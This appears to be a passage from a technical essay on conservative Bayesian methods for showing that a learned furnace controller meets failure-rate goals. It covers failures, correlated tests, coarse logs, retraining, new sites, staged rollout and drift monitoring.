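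According to Zhao and colleagues, the assessor should estimate what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved as good as claimed after long operation, and then lower that fraction to allow for doubtful data. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a run of successful projects, eight successes out of eight give a probability of 9/10 that the next project will succeed. But here a success is a controller that meets the goal of 10⁻⁶, and showing that takes 3 million failure-free hours per controller. Eight controllers would take 24 million hours, about a hundred times the hours the manufacturer saves on the ninth. Few manufacturers of learned controllers have a record close to that.

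Failure-free simulation and proofs about the network can raise θ to the extent that the simulator and the proofs' assumptions are sound. Hours that helped to justify θ cannot also count toward *T*, because that would count the same evidence twice.

Zhao and colleagues instead expect their 90% to come from conventional safety channels that back up the learned software and are simple enough to verify. For the furnace, this could be an output monitor that blocks dangerous valve commands. The claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour would then apply to the controller and monitor together, and θ would mostly be the probability that the monitor has no design fault, as in Littlewood and Rushby's argument about two channels. The monitor would have to be separate from the trip system, or the owner would count the same protection twice.

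Without such a monitor, even a confidence of 0.5 that a network meets a goal of 10⁻⁶ seems generous. With that confidence, the method requires slightly more test hours than the classical bound.

### What one failure does

A single dangerous failure changes the worst case. A controller far better than its goal would hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the controller is not that good. The assessor now has to state a lower limit on the rate, the best that current technology could achieve. If the assessor cannot rule out a rate of zero, no amount of further testing is enough. With θ = 0.9 and a lower limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the theorem requires about a million test hours with one failure, compared with 83,000 with none. The classical figure for one failure is 474,000 hours.

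Salako and Muhammad found a similar effect for protection systems. To predict success on future demands after a failure, an assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. If the assessor's statements divide the possible PFDs into only two ranges, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many demands the software has handled.

This follows from how little the assessor was able to state, although it looks excessively harsh. A manufacturer who plans to rely on a high θ should work out beforehand how much more testing a failure would require. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison for cars, a claim that would take 5 billion miles by the classical method with 43 deaths takes 79 billion by theirs.

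### When the test hours are not independent

All these formulas treat each hour as an independent trial. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that is reasonable when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings reset between them. A trip system may meet these conditions, but a furnace controller runs continuously, and one hour often resembles the next.

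The model in Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lets an assessor doubt that trials are independent without having to rule independence out. It adds one parameter, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first. A controller that fails with probability *x* per hour then passes a test of any length with probability 1 − *x*, so a long failure-free record is no stronger evidence that *x* is small than a single failure-free hour.

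Suppose the furnace assessor still has θ = 0.9 but assigns a 1% probability to the test hours being positively correlated. In the worst case, all of that 1% is assigned to a controller with a rate just above 10⁻⁵ whose test hours are all alike.

| Failure-free hours | Confidence in 10⁻⁵ if hours are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 83,000 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
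| 450,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 1,560,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 5,000,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

Doubt about whether the test challenges the controller makes little difference at first, raising the test time needed for 95% confidence from 83,000 to 101,000 hours. But as failure-free hours accumulate, confidence peaks at about 98% and then falls. A controller that just meets the goal of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour has only a 0.7% chance of running for 5 million hours without a failure. An unacceptable controller would almost always pass a test that never challenges it, so that explanation eventually becomes more likely.

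Salako and Zhao show that this happens for any positive amount of doubt about correlation, as long as the assessor's goal is above zero. Confidence keeps rising if the software may be completely free of faults, but the developers of a learned controller cannot claim this possibility. In one of their examples with 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. With 0.35% doubt, the bound is 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

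The fall comes partly from how little the assessor has stated. It would come later if the assessor could also justify some confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁷. Still, a record much better than the developers aimed for is a good reason to check the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may have been too easy or the test oracle may have missed failures. For the furnace, engineers could trigger a harmless fault and see whether the instruments record it. A few isolated failures can even help in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that every trial has the same outcome.

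### Logs that do not record the type of failure

An operating log may record that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. Their made-up example is a log of 50,000 decisions under one set of driving conditions: 49,996 correct decisions, two needless interventions and two missed interventions. A coarser log would record only that there were four failures.

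Salako and Muhammad show that treating the four failures as one kind can be dangerously optimistic, even with the conservative method. The two logs lead to the same result as long as nothing fails. In a separate scenario, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the analysis accounts for the failure's type, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ further correct decisions, a thousand times as many as the coarse analysis requires.

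With weaker prior evidence, no number is enough. If the assessor can state a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type of failure, they cannot rule out that every acceptable monitor makes only needless interventions and never misses a hazard. In that worst case, a single missed hazard proves that the monitor is unacceptable, but the assessor can't identify one from the coarse log because it doesn't record which type of failure occurred.

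If the log cannot be improved, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures and using the lowest value. Four failures of two types, for example, can be divided in five ways. Adding a second column is not enough to improve the log, because once a monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened from the recorded data, usually with a simulator. If a furnace monitor closes a fuel valve, flame and gas readings from just before the closure can help show whether the burner was out.

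### Carrying hours over to a new version

After retraining, the count of failure-free hours returns to zero unless other evidence links the new version to the old one. Developers often have some reason to think the new version is at least as good. Zhao and colleagues account for this with a prior on the failure rates before and after the change. The assessor states θ for the old version, as before, and a second probability, φ, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

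In the worst case, only three possibilities remain:

| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at the goal, ε | at the goal, ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| just above *p* | just above *p* | 1 − θ |
| as low as technology allows | just above *p* | 1 − φ |

The old version's failure-free hours are evidence against the second possibility, but only hours on the new version can be evidence against the third, in which the old controller was excellent and retraining ruined it.

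Suppose the old furnace controller completed 83,000 failure-free hours, just enough for 95% confidence with θ = 0.9. The new version then needs the following hours to reach the same confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | Failure-free hours on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 24,000 |
| 90% | 146,000 |
| 80% | 219,000 |

Even a doubt of one in a hundred requires more than a quarter of the original test hours. When φ is 80%, the new version needs far more hours than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox for cars, where a version with φ = 0.8 needs 170 million miles after its predecessor needed only 69 million. This happens because θ applies directly only to the old version, and the assessor's trust in the new one depends on the weaker comparison. If the assessor can justify θ = 0.9 for the new version on its own evidence,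 starting again with 83,000 hours is better unless φ is above about 96%.

A longer record for the old version reduces the new test hours required, but only up to a point. With φ = 99%, no new hours would be needed if the old version had between about 115,000 and 1.5 million hours. Above 1.5 million, the requirement rises again, because such a good record fits best with an old version that was much better than its goal, which is no evidence about the new version.

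### Evidence that a new version is no worse

A φ of 99% is hard to justify. By the rule for successive successes, it would take 98 earlier updates, all known to be no worse, which is more than 24 years of quarterly retraining. Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated testing in simulators before each release, libraries of regression tests, and verification that keeps learning within safety constraints. The furnace's developers could replay every recorded failure and near miss, run both versions in the simulator under the same disturbances, and investigate each case where the new version does worse. They could also make the comparison easier by restricting what retraining may change, for instance to the settings used in cold starts.

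A falling number of incidents over several versions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In earlier work, Zhao and others fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports on how often human drivers took over from the software, and the models could predict how often later takeovers would happen. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless argue against using such predictions to decide whether a car is safe. A downward trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and if the latest one made the software much worse, the prediction would not change until the next failure. The number of takeovers also depends on the drivers, who may become less alert as the software improves. Furnace operators who correct the controller by hand could become less alert in the same way.

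An update to the controller can also make an unchanged protection system less effective. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that accepting an update is safe only if engineers recheck the assumptions behind the runtime guard. It recommends recording for each change what changed, which safeguard depends on it, what the engineers rechecked and which hazards remain unresolved. For example, if the new version heats the furnace chamber less evenly, the position of the trip sensor may no longer be adequate, even if the controller fails less often.

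### Moving to a new site

Moving to a new site changes the situations a controller operates in, but not the controller itself. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the two-rate method to a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the paper uses these figures to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

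In the example, the required bound is one failure in 1,000 scenarios, and the assessor starts with 80% confidence in a goal of one in 10,000 for each season. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in the bound is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 old winter scenarios replace only about 120 new summer ones, and further winter driving adds almost nothing.

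This gain is modest, and the 90% is open to question. Fewer adverse scenarios mean fewer failures only if the engineers have correctly identified which conditions are adverse for this controller. A network that copes with rain but not with low sun could do worse in summer. A furnace site with fewer door openings at low fire could still have a draughty loading gate.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for later work. Two earlier papers, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou wrote with other colleagues in 2022 and 2024, address evidence from before a change. According to Salako and Muhammad, the first assumes that the change is an improvement, and the second uses prior confidence that the software has no faults. The second approach suits a simple interlock much better than a neural network.

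### Staged deployment

According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a system only by deploying it, but they need confidence in it before they may deploy it. The assessment before deployment can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

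Strigini (2025) illustrates how such doubt affects the risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the model is one of the worse ones. Safe operation under strict monitoring soon lowers this figure, because an accident rate of 10⁻² would quickly be noticed.

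*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a plan for introducing a new system in stages. At first only a few units operate, to keep the risk acceptable, and safe operation then justifies a larger number. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period.

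If we are 90% confident that the furnace controller's dangerous failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶, the worst-case chance of at least one dangerous failure in the next month is as follows.

| Failure-free hours so far | 1 furnace | 10 furnaces | 100 furnaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 10.7% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.35% | 2.8% | 13.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

A manufacturer who accepts a 3% chance per month of a failure somewhere in the fleet could run ten furnaces after 10,000 failure-free hours. A hundred furnaces would exceed that limit even after 100,000 failure-free hours, mainly because the monthly chance of a failure in a fleet that size is 7% even when the controller exactly meets its goal.

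Starting with fewer furnaces hardly reduces the chance of a failure in the first month, since nearly all of that chance comes from the original 10% doubt, but it does limit the damage. If the controller fails at 10⁻³ per hour and the manufacturer takes a week to learn of a failure and withdraw the controller, one furnace would have an average of 0.17 further failures in that week, and a hundred furnaces would have 17. The trip system has to protect against failures during this first stage, so engineers should test it before the rollout begins.

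The table uses a different worst case from the earlier calculations because the question is different. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior can be conservative for one question and optimistic for another. For example, after 10,000 failure-free hours, the prior that is worst for the claim of 10⁻⁵ gives an average failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The worst case for the average is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost three times as high.

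*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a phased update can leave several versions running in one fleet. The manufacturer then has to log which version ran on which furnace and count each version's hours separately.

### Noticing drift

A controller's operational profile can drift even if nobody changes the controller or moves it. Operators change their habits, valves wear, and the gas supplier changes the mixture. This drift can raise the dangerous failure rate, and counting failures is a slow way to detect the rise. If the rate rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, a single furnace would still run for 14 months on average before the next dangerous failure.

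*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) mentions using safety performance indicators to check whether a safety case's claims remain valid during operation. Each claim gets a measurement and a limit that triggers a review. For the furnace, the claim that the plant matches the test conditions could have indicators for fuel composition, load, start-ups, repairs and door openings. The claim that the instruments detect dangerous failures could have an indicator for disagreements between the trip sensors and additional thermometers.

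Common events reveal drift much sooner than failures do. Suppose operators opened the door at low fire about once every 100 hours during the test, or 7.3 times a month. If the owner orders a review whenever a month has 16 or more such openings, chance will trigger a review about once every 23 years while the true frequency stays the same. If the true frequency doubles, a review will follow after 2.6 months on average.

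Rare combinations are harder to monitor. Suppose the door used to be open while one blower was down once in fifty years, and this now happens every two years. The owner will probably see nothing unusual for a year or more. Tracking each condition separately, such as how often a blower needs repair and how often the door opens during repairs, reveals the change sooner. That works only for triggers the engineers already know about. For the others, they can compare the general pattern of sensor readings with the test record, and treat any increase in trips or manual corrections as a warning even if no single indicator has crossed its limit.

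When a review confirms that the profile has changed, the owner is in much the same position as after a move to a new site. The old hours still partly support the claim if good evidence shows that the new conditions are no worse. Until the owner has that evidence, they can restore the basis of the original claim faster by returning to the test conditions, for instance by forbidding door openings at low fire, than by collecting new hours.
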